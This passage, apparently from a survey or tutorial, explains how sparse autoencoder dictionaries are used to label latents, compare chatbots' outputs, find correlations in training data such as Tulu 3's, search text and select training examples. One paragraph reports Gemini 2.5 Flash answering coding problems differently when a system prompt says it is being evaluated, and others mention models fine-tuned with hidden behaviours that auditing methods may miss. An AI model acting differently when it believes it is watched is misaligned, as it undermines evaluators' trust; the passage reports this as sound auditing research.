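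In their preference study, Movva and colleagues used 32 latents with four active for all seven datasets. A dictionary for a language model's activations may need tens of thousands of latents to cover a wide range of text, but they found that pairs of responses differ in only a few ways. They tested dictionaries with 16 to 128 latents. Increasing the size from 32 to 128 lowered the share of latents with an accurate label and no near-duplicate from 39.3% to 29.2%, and didn't improve predictions of the raters' choices. Duplicates lengthen the list and can also hide effects. If two latents both track emojis, a regression may divide the effect between them and make each look unimportant.

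The larger dictionary still had more useful latents in total, about 37 compared with 13. On one dataset, the number of distinct latents rose from 24 to 72. A small dictionary is therefore better for a short summary of what predicts raters' choices, but it can omit many of the ways in which responses differ. Movva and colleagues say the choice is a matter of judgement and suggest a higher M for more varied data and a higher K for very long responses. O'Neill and colleagues used much larger dictionaries for their scientific abstracts, with 3,072 to 9,216 latents and 16 to 64 active.

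Bussmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in dictionaries for language models: larger ones reconstruct activations better but often do worse on later tasks. They cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. This is compatible with the Gemma results, where larger dictionaries did better, because an existing dictionary has to cover whatever subject comes up, and the analyst needs to inspect only the latents that stand out. With a dictionary of only 32 latents, the analyst will probably read every label, so each poor latent is more of a nuisance.

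### What a dictionary leaves out

An existing dictionary may have gaps that its user can't see. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary through an online service with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so they chose only shorter texts. They also found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, and suggest that the other 4,015 labels may be missing because Goodfire removed harmful latents. Goodfire says it removed about 30% of the latents for the 8B model and about 3.5% for the 70B model. The 70B figure is roughly 2,300 latents, which would leave about 1,700 missing labels unexplained.

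Goodfire removed latents associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, though safety researchers could ask for access. This is a sensible precaution in a service that lets customers steer a model, but an auditor checking chat logs for sexual content or instructions for violence may need those latents. Without them, a search that finds nothing could mean either that the logs are clean or that the dictionary has no latent for the problem.

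In one of Jiang and colleagues' search tests, the dictionary scored 0.063 at finding sexually explicit text in the Pile, compared with 0.436 for a search that used text embeddings and a language model to expand the query. The dictionary still had a latent for erotic passages, so the removals may not explain its low score.

Goodfire has deprecated its demo and API, according to a February 2026 notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Analysts can still run the dictionaries themselves, because Goodfire released them openly (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Doing so avoids the service's token limit, but analysts should check which latents and labels the files contain.

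Small custom dictionaries also have gaps, mostly for rare concepts. Movva and Milli's team list example concepts from five preference datasets, and the rarest occurs in 4% of pairs. A harmful pattern that occurs in one pair out of 1,000 is unlikely to get its own latent in a dictionary of 32. With either kind of dictionary, an auditor can add a few texts that contain the concept and check whether any latent distinguishes them from the other texts. The planted Croatian texts exposed the gap in the smaller Gemma dictionary in this way. If no latent does, it is safer to have an LLM judge look for the concept directly.

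## Naming the latents and discarding those without a clear meaning

Once an analyst has a dictionary, they have to work out what each interesting latent tracks, or conclude that it can't be described. A person can read examples for 32 latents but not for 65,536, so researchers usually have language models write and test the labels.

### Writing a label

The usual way to name a latent is to contrast texts that activate it with texts that don't. Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten of each and mark every token on which the latent is active. They ask the model for the most specific property that the first group has and the second lacks. They also tell it to look at the words before the marked tokens, because an activation at one token can depend on everything that came before it. For example, a latent for sarcasm might be active only on the full stop of a sarcastic sentence.

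Counterexamples help to rule out trivial labels. Ten chatbot answers may all be polite and in English, and without counterexamples a language model could mistake either property for the concept the latent represents.

For preference data, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs from the top 5% of a latent's activations and asked what most clearly distinguished the responses. They did this with five different samples, then kept the label that scored best on held-out pairs.

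### Scoring a label

A label's fidelity is how well it predicts the latent's activations on new examples. To test this, an LLM judge decides whether the label applies to each of a set of new texts, without seeing the activations. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the judge's answer matches whether the latent was active. Correlation also accounts for activation strength.

Suppose an analyst has two candidate labels for a latent and tests them on ten chatbot responses:

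| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge on "uses emojis" | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Judge on "cheerful tone" | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

With "uses emojis", the judge's answers match the latent on responses 1 to 3 and 7 to 10, so the accuracy is 0.7. With "cheerful tone", they match on responses 3 to 5 and 7 to 10, which is also 0.7. To calculate the correlation, we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

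r = Σ(a − ā)(j − j̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(j − j̄)²)

Here a is the activation, j is the judge's answer, and ā and j̄ are their averages, 2 and 0.4. The correlation is 10/√(88 × 2.4), or about 0.69, for "uses emojis" and −3/√(88 × 2.4), or about −0.21, for "cheerful tone". The two labels have the same accuracy, although only the first fits the responses that activate the latent most.

Two common accuracy scores are detection, in which the judge decides whether a text contains any token that activates the latent, and fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether one highlighted token does. In an older method called simulation, a language model predicts how strongly the latent activates at a token. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that simulation is expensive and works well only with a capable model.

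Accuracy can also mislead if the test texts are badly chosen. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in 10,000. A random sample will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" would get a perfect score, even though it omits Los Angeles, because the judge correctly answers "no" every time. The reverse happens with a latent that is active almost everywhere.

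Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range, and ask it to put them in order. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. They checked the method on 80 synthetic latents, pairing each correct label with a false one that swapped the middle and high activations. Their score ranked the correct label higher in all 80 cases, while yes-or-no scores did so in at most 22.

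Label scores also vary from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma 2 dictionary five times with different random seeds and got an average of 0.839. When two dictionaries are each scored once, a difference below about 0.016 could easily be noise. Chanin tested some other measures on artificial data with known concepts, but label scores can't be tested this way because they need real text.

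### The filter for preference data

Movva and colleagues test each candidate label on 300 held-out pairs, chosen at random from those where the latent is not zero. GPT-5 mini scores each pair +1 if response A shows the labelled concept more, −1 if response B does and 0 if neither does. The researchers then correlate these scores with the latent's signed activations.

They keep a latent only if its correlation is significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 32 latents, the probability of getting so strong a correlation by chance must be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. On average, 19.6 of the 32 latents passed, and 18 of those didn't duplicate another. That is 56% of the dictionary, but the same paper reports 39.3% for this measure in its comparison of dictionary sizes, so the true share is uncertain.

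Passing the filter means only that a label does better than chance. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a label with that correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the activations. The average correlation was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11%. These percentages are low partly because the judge makes mistakes and partly because its three possible answers are compared with a continuous range of activations. Movva and colleagues treat labels as a starting point and recommend reading pairs from across the latent's range.

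The test also leaves out pairs on which the latent is zero, so it can miss a label that is too broad. Suppose a latent tracks emojis in greetings but has the label "uses emojis". The label could score well on the 300 pairs even if it also fits thousands of pairs where the latent is zero. Adding some of those pairs to the test would expose the problem.

### Latents that resist naming

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose distinguish these cases with a test that needs no label. They show a person or a language model four short texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

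They tried this themselves on 56 latents from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.85) but tended to be slightly lower.

Results can be worse in other fields. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that predicts protein structures. Only 61 of 141 latents did significantly better than chance at the 0.05 level, and about seven would be expected to pass by luck. The sample left out the most frequently active latents, almost none of which had been clearly interpretable in an earlier comparison.

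**Dead latents** are never active, so there is nothing to label. Zhang and Wang treat them as a possible sign that a dictionary has more latents than there are concepts to represent. Their number depends on how the dictionary was trained, so they are worth counting in each new one. A latent in an existing dictionary may also be inactive only because the texts under study don't contain what it detects. For example, a latent for programming errors will probably never be active on restaurant reviews, but it may work well on code.

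**Dense latents** are active on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. Gao and colleagues examined several dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and in each the two densest latents tracked position. One was more active near the beginning of the text and the other later on. A language model used to find a shared topic would easily miss this pattern.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They removed the directions of one dictionary's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new dictionary on what was left and found almost no dense latents in it. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents reappeared. This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

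The researchers identified what some of the dense latents reflect. In the layer 25 dictionary, 21 dense latents (about a fifth of the total) promoted or suppressed next tokens starting with a particular letter. Others tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

Some pairs of latents seemed to track different things depending on what a text was about. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team amplified such latents as the model wrote and had an LLM judge match the output to examples of each latent's activity. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A labeller who sees one example from each of ten documents would therefore probably find nothing in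 common among them, even if the latent has a clear role within each document.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Gao and colleagues had also found pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions, and suspected that the less active latent in each pair was a training failure that cancelled out errors in the other. Sun and colleagues think such pairs represent the two ends of a single scale.

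The 10% threshold is a poor guide for small dictionaries trained on whole texts. If four of 32 latents are active for an average pair of responses, the average latent is active on 12.5% of pairs. In one of Movva and colleagues' datasets, a latent for headings, lists and bold text was active on 45% of pairs and still had a clear label.

**Polysemantic latents** respond to several unrelated things, so a label may describe only one of them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) points out that dictionaries with the best possible sparsity and reconstruction routinely mix concepts.

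Zhang and Wang studied more than 600 dictionaries and ranked the latents in each by their average share of the total activation. Using the label, the judge ordered the three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it wasn't significant for JumpReLU dictionaries. But the latents with the lower score are the ones that contribute most to the representation, so an average over all latents makes a dictionary look slightly better than it is in use.

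**Latents that are clear only at high activation** are also common. In Paulo and Belrose's test, people's accuracy rose from 65% overall to 78% on the strongest activations. For the clearest latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even on the weakest activations, so low values aren't always noise. Still, an analyst who counts every document that activates a latent will include many weak cases that may not fit the label. Setting a minimum activation would remove these cases, but also some faint examples of the concept.

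### How good latents get bad labels

Labels are often too narrow because the language model that wrote them saw only the examples that activated the latent most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found this with labels for latents in a small Llama model. When the judge predicted from the label that a latent would be active, it was right 85% of the time. However, it found only 64% of the cases where the latent was active. The strongest examples often came from one or a few languages, so the labels missed weaker activations in others.

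*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels scored significantly better when they were written from examples across the whole range of activations rather than only the strongest ones. Movva and colleagues still write labels from the top 5%, but test them on the full range of non-zero activations, which should reveal many labels that are too narrow.

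A label can also be too broad, often because the counterexamples are too easy to distinguish from the activating texts. Suppose a latent tracks complaints about cold food, and the non-activating texts are about football and taxes. The label "restaurant reviews" separates the activating texts from the non-activating ones perfectly. To get a more precise label, the analyst could add favourable reviews and complaints about slow service to the non-activating texts.

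A label can also fit the texts it was written from but not the texts under study. Jiang and colleagues found an example when comparing several generations of OpenAI models. One latent became more closely associated with role-play prompts in newer models' responses. Its existing label was "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena", but when they wrote a new label from the responses, it described giving human qualities to objects and settings. They tested for this with an LLM judge and found that newer models did it more. With the old label, they might have tested for descriptions of nature instead.

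### What relabelling changed in search

Labels matter even more in search, because they determine which latents the search uses. In Jiang and colleagues' retrieval test, each query described a property, such as text that switches between languages. The system looked for latents with labels similar to the query, then ranked the documents by those latents' activations. It would therefore miss even a latent that tracked the property perfectly if the label didn't describe that property.

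The researchers wrote new labels using chatbot conversations and the Pile, which improved search on similar datasets without any change to the dictionary. They concluded that retrieval works best when the documents are similar to the texts used for labelling. Poor search results may therefore be a reason to write new labels, which takes far fewer resources than training a new dictionary.

Most projects don't need to relabel every latent. To compare datasets, Jiang and colleagues relabelled only the 200 latents whose frequency differed most. This saves money, but the shortlist should be based on activations alone. If the analyst first removes latents whose old labels look irrelevant, a mislabelled latent may be removed before its label can be corrected.

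### Reporting what remains unexplained

Discarding latents does little harm if the aim is to find a few concepts to test. It is riskier to present the remaining labels as a full account of what a model uses. About 40% of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied at layer 25 were partly aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. These latents were hard to interpret from the texts that activated them, so a filter based on labels could discard them. Yet removing some of them changed how uncertain the model was about its next token much more than removing random latents did.

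How much a summary leaves out depends on how strongly the discarded latents activate, as well as how many there are. Suppose a text activates four latents with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the strongest is discarded because it has no usable label. A summary of the other three covers 75% of the active latents but only 60% of the total activation.

With preference data, the analyst can also measure how much predictive information is lost. In Movva and colleagues' study, the latents predicted preferences better than guessing, with an average gain in AUC that was 84% of the gain from the original embeddings and 67% of the gain from a reward model trained for comparison. Repeating the calculation with only the labelled latents would show how much more is lost by discarding the rest.

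| What a summary can miss | What to report |
|---|---|
| Information the dictionary doesn't capture | Explained variance, and how well the latents predict the raters' choices compared with the original embeddings |
| Latents without a usable label | Their number, their share of the total activation, and how much predictions worsen without them |
| Activity that the remaining labels don't describe | The fidelity of each label, with examples of strong, medium and weak activation |

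An unlabelled latent with a large effect should stay in the results. The analyst can list it by number, for instance as "latent 17, no clear meaning, strongly associated with rejected responses", and include a few examples. Someone who knows the subject may recognise a pattern in them that the language model missed.

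## Summarising and comparing datasets

Once a dictionary has labels, an analyst can treat a collection of texts as a table, with a row for each document and a column for each latent. Jiang and colleagues use such tables for four tasks: finding differences between datasets, finding unexpected correlations within a dataset, grouping documents by a chosen property and searching for documents with a given property. They use the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary throughout.

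### Differences between datasets

To compare two datasets, the analyst calculates how many documents in each activate a latent at least once, then ranks the latents by the difference. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same five prompts:

| Latent | Active on chatbot A's answers | Active on chatbot B's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | +60 points |
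| Apologies | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | −20 points |
| English text | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 |

The emoji latent stands out most. To find what is unusual about one dataset among several, Jiang and colleagues take each latent's frequency in that dataset and subtract its highest frequency in any of the others. If a third chatbot's answers activated the emoji latent 60% of the time, chatbot A's lead would shrink to 20 percentage points.

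The researchers first tested this on known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres, and chatbot answers in a particular tone with ordinary answers. GPT-5 then compared the labels of the top five latents with the true genre or tone, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related label and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both datasets and described the main difference in a sentence. These descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the sparse autoencoder was clearly worse on genres and about equal on tones.

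GPT-5 may have scored some latents too low. For a tone called "organized", one of the top labels was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which GPT-5 marked as only related. But the instruction for that tone was to write answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the label described the answers more precisely than the tone's name did.

In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues looked for differences that nobody had planted. They collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts from Grok 4 and nine other leading models of 2025. A language model relabelled the latents with the largest differences and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge then checked each hypothesis against every answer. Grok 4 asked for more context or detail 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest. For example, when a riddle about a carton of eggs ended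 by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok 4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before and went through the possible readings.

Two baselines without a sparse autoencoder produced many of the same findings. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash described how the answers to each prompt differed, and the researchers then summarised or clustered the descriptions. The clustering baseline showed that Grok 4 tends to end by inviting further conversation, with a lead of 46 points. Ambiguity also appeared in both baselines' hypotheses, but these were broader and had leads of about 18 points.

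On average, the sparse autoencoder's hypotheses had larger confirmed differences than those of either baseline, probably in part because their wording was more specific. Its top hypothesis for Gemini 2.5 Pro was that answers open with an eager phrase such as "Of course!", and the judge confirmed a difference of 51 points. The clustering baseline described the same habit as engaging or appreciative opening remarks, and the difference was 13 points. When only two datasets were compared, however, the sparse autoencoder's hypotheses together covered about as many answers as the baselines' did, or slightly fewer.

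It also used two to eight times fewer tokens to generate its hypotheses:

| Comparison | Sparse autoencoder | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two related models, LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Coding answers with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

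The sparse autoencoder method saves the most tokens when many models are compared, because the reader model processes each answer only once, while the baselines reprocess the answers for every comparison. How much money this saves depends on prices, since most of the method's tokens in the first and third comparisons went through a 70-billion-parameter reader model.

Confirming a difference does not establish its cause. In the third comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved coding problems either with no system prompt or with one saying that it was being evaluated. With the evaluation prompt, its answers were more likely to state the problem's objective and work through it in steps. A prompt saying that the model was deployed in production also made its answers more structured, so much of the effect may come from having any such prompt rather than from the mention of evaluation.

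### A stronger baseline

One weakness of these results is that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the labels, condensed them into hypotheses and judged whether the hypotheses were true. If it misclassifies sarcasm, for instance, it could repeat the error at every stage and judge a false hypothesis to be true.

Another is the score. The difference in confirmed frequency combines how common a behaviour is with how well it distinguishes the models, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out. They have a judge compare pairs of answers and record two numbers. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those in which the expected model shows it more. The combined score is then:

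score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. One that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time also scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. The first could be a rare and serious fault and the second is barely better than a coin toss, so it makes sense to report frequency and accuracy separately.

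Kempf and colleagues, who include one of Jiang's co-authors, improved both methods and tested them on 500 new prompts. One change worth copying is that they gave the reader model the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" They pooled activations only over the answer.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons. They differed mainly in the kind of hypothesis they produced. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer one used more tables, while the sparse autoencoder's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, which make up tables in Markdown. The researchers also counted tables without a judge and found them in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

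In another comparison, Kempf and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Length is a property of the whole answer, so it is easy to miss when looking for individual latents. Neither method worked on a third model, trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers to the 1,000 prompts used for the search.

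These results conflict with Jiang's less than they may seem to, because Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time, while Jiang's clearest gains came from comparing many. For a single pair of models, it is probably better to start with a language model and then use a sparse autoencoder as a second check for details of wording and formatting. The case for a sparse autoencoder is stronger when many models are compared repeatedly, because its activations can be reused.

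### Differences in what models predict

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compare how well two models predict existing text, rather than comparing the answers the models write. They used about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. For each word, they combined a 768-number embedding of the word in its context with the probability that each model gave the word. They then trained a dictionary of 3,000 latents on these 770-number vectors.

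Each vector had so many embedding entries that a dictionary could reconstruct it well without encoding the two probabilities. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scaled the probabilities up until they made up 70% of each vector's magnitude. They kept a latent only if the two models' probabilities differed substantially on the words that activated it most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones.

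Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text overall (lower is better), can obscure differences in what models predict well. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9 on this text, compared with 9.9 for the version without chat training. Yet 17 of the 26 differences between them favoured the chat version, for example on features of narrative style. Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B had almost the same perplexity, 8.77 and 8.76, but comparisons between these two model families produced the most differences. The Llama models were better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and the OLMo models were better at predicting commas and semicolons.

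A model that predicts a word well in someone else's text doesn't necessarily use that word more often in its own. To check, Tjuatja and Neubig had the two 13B models write 500 texts each and counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas. The frequencies of six strings differed significantly in the expected direction, though only three would pass a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. The method is a reasonable source of hypotheses about what a model will write, but each hypothesis needs to be tested with a count like this.

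### Unexpected correlations

The second task is to find pairs of concepts that occur together within one dataset. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Gerlof Bouma described in 2009 for finding words that go together:

NPMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ) / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) and P(j) are the shares of documents that activate latents i and j, and P(i, j) is the share that activates both. The top line compares the rate at which the latents occur together to the rate expected by chance. The bottom line rescales the result to be 1 if the latents always occur together, close to −1 if they almost never do, and 0 if they are independent.

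Suppose that 20 of 1,000 texts activate a latent for Croatian, 50 activate a latent for emojis and 10 activate both. If the two latents activated independently, we would expect 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of the texts, or one text, to activate both. The actual share is 0.01, ten times higher. Using logarithms to base 10, the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is log(10) / −log(0.01) = 1/2 = 0.5.

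NPMI is symmetric, so an analyst has to calculate separately how often each concept comes with the other. In this example, half of the Croatian texts have emojis, but only a fifth of the texts with emojis are Croatian. Rare latents are also a problem, because two latents that are active on only one text, the same one, have an NPMI of 1. It is therefore sensible to require a minimum number of documents.

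Most strong correlations are obvious, such as dogs with pets, so Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of latents that have a high NPMI but labels with dissimilar embeddings. They also use a language model to remove latents for grammar and formatting, and they discard pairs that are active on the same tokens because these often represent one concept under two labels. The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, so even a strict filter can leave a long list that someone has to read.

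To test the method, the researchers hid ten generated texts among 990 from the Pile. The planted texts included Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The sparse autoencoder recovered the planted correlations. A language model also read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations, but whether it found the planted ones depended only on the order of the texts.

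The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which the language model read in ten batches. With 100 planted baseball texts, the model noticed the slang in all ten batches, but with 20 it missed the slang every time. With 100 planted Croatian texts, it noticed the emojis in only one batch.

This is good evidence that the sparse autoencoder's list contains the correlations, but weaker evidence that an analyst would notice them. Jiang and colleagues knew which correlations they had planted and searched the labels for words such as "Croatian", "Slavic" and "emoji". Someone without that knowledge would have to spot the pair among all the others.

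On real data, the method showed that in internet comments, latents for offensive language tend to occur with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, it linked questions and answers with software, and biographies with lists of categories. Reading the texts showed that the first link came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second from Wikipedia. An LLM judge confirmed most of the broader correlations the researchers drew from the pairs of latents. The language model's own suggestions were often true but trivial, for example that writing about music mentions songs.

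### A phrase that Tulu 3 learned

The most convincing use of these correlations is on the public training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a large set of prompts, each paired with an example response. Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 of these pairs and looked for latents in the prompts that correlated with latents in the responses. Prompt latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) correlated with response latents for "hope".

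This seemed odd, so the researchers read the examples and found that many responses to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The developers of Tulu 3 had generated these responses with another model, which they had instructed to include the phrase. It is unclear whether they meant Tulu 3 to learn it. The language-model baseline proposed 100 correlations for the same data, but not this one.

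The researchers now had support for a presence claim, that the phrase is in the training data and tends to follow certain prompts. Anyone can confirm this by searching the data for the phrase. But a model doesn't learn every pattern in its training data, and several properties of the prompts could have been responsible for this one. The researchers compared different parts of the dataset and identified five candidates, including having several numbered parts and having a character, as in a word problem about someone buying apples.

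They then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to Tulu 3. The model produced the phrase more often when a problem had several parts and a character than when it had a single part and no character. It also produced the phrase for some coding questions of the first kind, so the behaviour partly extended beyond mathematics. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the phrase.

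The evidence for a reliance claim about the trained model's behaviour comes from the new prompts, which show that changing the form of a question changes how often Tulu 3 uses the phrase. The comparison with Meta's version suggests that Tulu 3 learned to use the phrase from its own fine-tuning. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the sentence in its data.

Tulu 3 is probably not unusual. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that unintended behaviours of this sort are widespread in open and frontier models, and that many can be traced to identifiable features of the training data. Its tools start from a behaviour and search the data for its source. Jiang and colleagues started from the data instead, which lets developers find a suspicious pattern before they train on it.

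### Grouping documents by a chosen property

Ordinary text embeddings tend to group documents by topic, even when the analyst cares about something else, such as tone. With an SAE embedding, the analyst can keep only the latents whose labels are relevant. Jiang and colleagues then measure the similarity of two documents with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one.

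Consider three solutions to mathematics problems:

| Solution | Active latents |
|---|---|
| 1 | shopping, money, "first" and "then" |
| 2 | shopping, money, "so" and "since" |
| 3 | apples, counting, "first" and "then" |

When we count all the latents, solutions 1 and 2 share two latents out of four, a similarity of 0.5, while solutions 1 and 3 share one out of five, a similarity of 0.2. If we keep only the latents for styles of reasoning, the similarity falls to 0 for solutions 1 and 2 and rises to 1 for solutions 1 and 3.

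The researchers did the same with 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". The solutions fell into three groups. Some used words such as "first" and "then", some explained their steps with "so" and "since", and some calculated directly. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. So did embeddings from a model that accepts instructions, even when the instruction was to group by style of reasoning.

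A language model checked the groups by assigning each solution to one of them, using only the groups' descriptions. Its assignments matched the original grouping for 55% to 75% of the solutions in each group, compared with about 33% for random guessing. For the groups made from ordinary embeddings, the range was 42% to 98%. The groups based on reasoning are distinct enough to be useful for exploring the data, but their boundaries are less clear than those between subjects such as money and time.

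The method failed to group tweets by sentiment or emotion, whichever latents the researchers kept. Ordinary embeddings also failed on these tweets. The researchers suggest that a dictionary may have many latents for sadness and few for surprise. Because the Jaccard index gives every latent equal weight, two kinds of sadness could look more different from each other than sadness does from surprise.

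### Searching for a property

Jiang and colleagues wanted to search for texts by a property, such as a chatbot getting stuck repeating itself, rather than by subject, as search engines usually do. They used the label-based search described earlier but added a step in which a language model removes the irrelevant latents and orders the rest before the system ranks the documents.

In the example of the chatbot that repeats itself, ordinary embeddings returned a text about a model whose memory was getting corrupted, while the sparse autoencoder returned a text that repeated the French words "de la peur" over and over.

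The researchers tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each. They scored the results with average precision. To calculate it, one takes each relevant document, works out what share of the results down to that point are relevant, and averages these shares. If the only two relevant documents come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The strongest baseline had a language model write phrases that might appear in a matching text, then searched for texts with similar embeddings. These are the averages over all queries:

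| Collection | Embeddings with generated phrases | Sparse autoencoder | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Combining the two rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces. The methods seem to find different documents, which is a good reason to use both.

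The figures only partly support Jiang and colleagues' view that the dictionary works best on texts like its training data. The sparse autoencoder had a clear lead on chat responses and reasoning traces, but also on short stories, and it lost on chat prompts. Similarity to the training data probably matters, but the kind of property seems to matter at least as much.

For prompts that contain emojis, average precision was 0.480 with the sparse autoencoder and 0.066 with the baseline. For prompts that mix languages, it was 0.810 and 0.235. It is hard to write a phrase that resembles all texts with emojis. Requests for a story have more typical wording, and for these the sparse autoencoder scored 0.110 and the baseline 0.719. Labels can also blur the difference between a property and a request for it. For example, when the query was for brief answers, the top latent was one for instructions to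 be brief.

### Selecting training data

Developers can also use latents to decide which examples to train on. Large training sets contain many near-duplicates, and a smaller, more varied selection can save time and money. In work at Meta, Yang, Nie and colleagues used latents to measure this variety (*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025). *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) applies the idea to images, using latents to distinguish common visual properties from rare ones.

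*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) selects 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 data. It trains a Matryoshka dictionary on embeddings of whole conversations and links the dictionary's narrow latents to broader ones that tend to be active on the same examples. It then adds examples to the selection step by step, favouring those that activate latents the selection doesn't yet cover well.

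It does this by giving each latent diminishing returns. Suppose a latent's contribution is the square root of its total activation over the selected examples. An example that adds 1 to the total raises the contribution from 0 to 1 if the total was 0, but only from 3 to about 3.16 if it was 9. On its own, this rule would also favour strange or badly written examples, because they often activate rare latents. Cui and colleagues therefore weight each example by a quality score. Their scoring model gives short examples higher scores, so they also limit how many examples can come from each range of lengths.

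Fine-tuning Qwen3 models of three sizes on the selection gave a higher average benchmark score at every size than fine-tuning on a random selection, the full dataset or the selection from any other method tested. On the 8B model, the lead over a method called MIG was 0.98 points, and the selection took about a fifth as long as MIG's. MIG uses a language model to tag every example, which the sparse autoencoder makes unnecessary. The quality scores and length limits also affect the selection, so the lead over random selection doesn't measure what the latents alone add.

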